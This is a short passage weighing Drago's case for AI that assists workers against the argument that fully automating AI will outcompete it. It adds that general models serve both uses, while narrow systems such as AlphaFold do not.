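Drago wants AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues expect AI that fully replaces workers to outcompete it, because a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a company can put a robot in each of a thousand rooms. Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, replies that tools for workers have far more customers, so their makers learn and improve faster. He thinks governments and investors have to act soon, since workers who have already lost their jobs can't buy the tools.

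OpenAI's leaders have rejected full automation too, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, though the company still sells agents that do whole tasks on their own. This suggests a problem with Drago's plan, since the same general model can power a tool that helps an accountant and an agent that replaces one, so money spent on the tool also improves the agent. His proposal for very capable but narrow systems, such as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, largely avoids this problem because skill at predicting protein shapes doesn't carry over to accounting.
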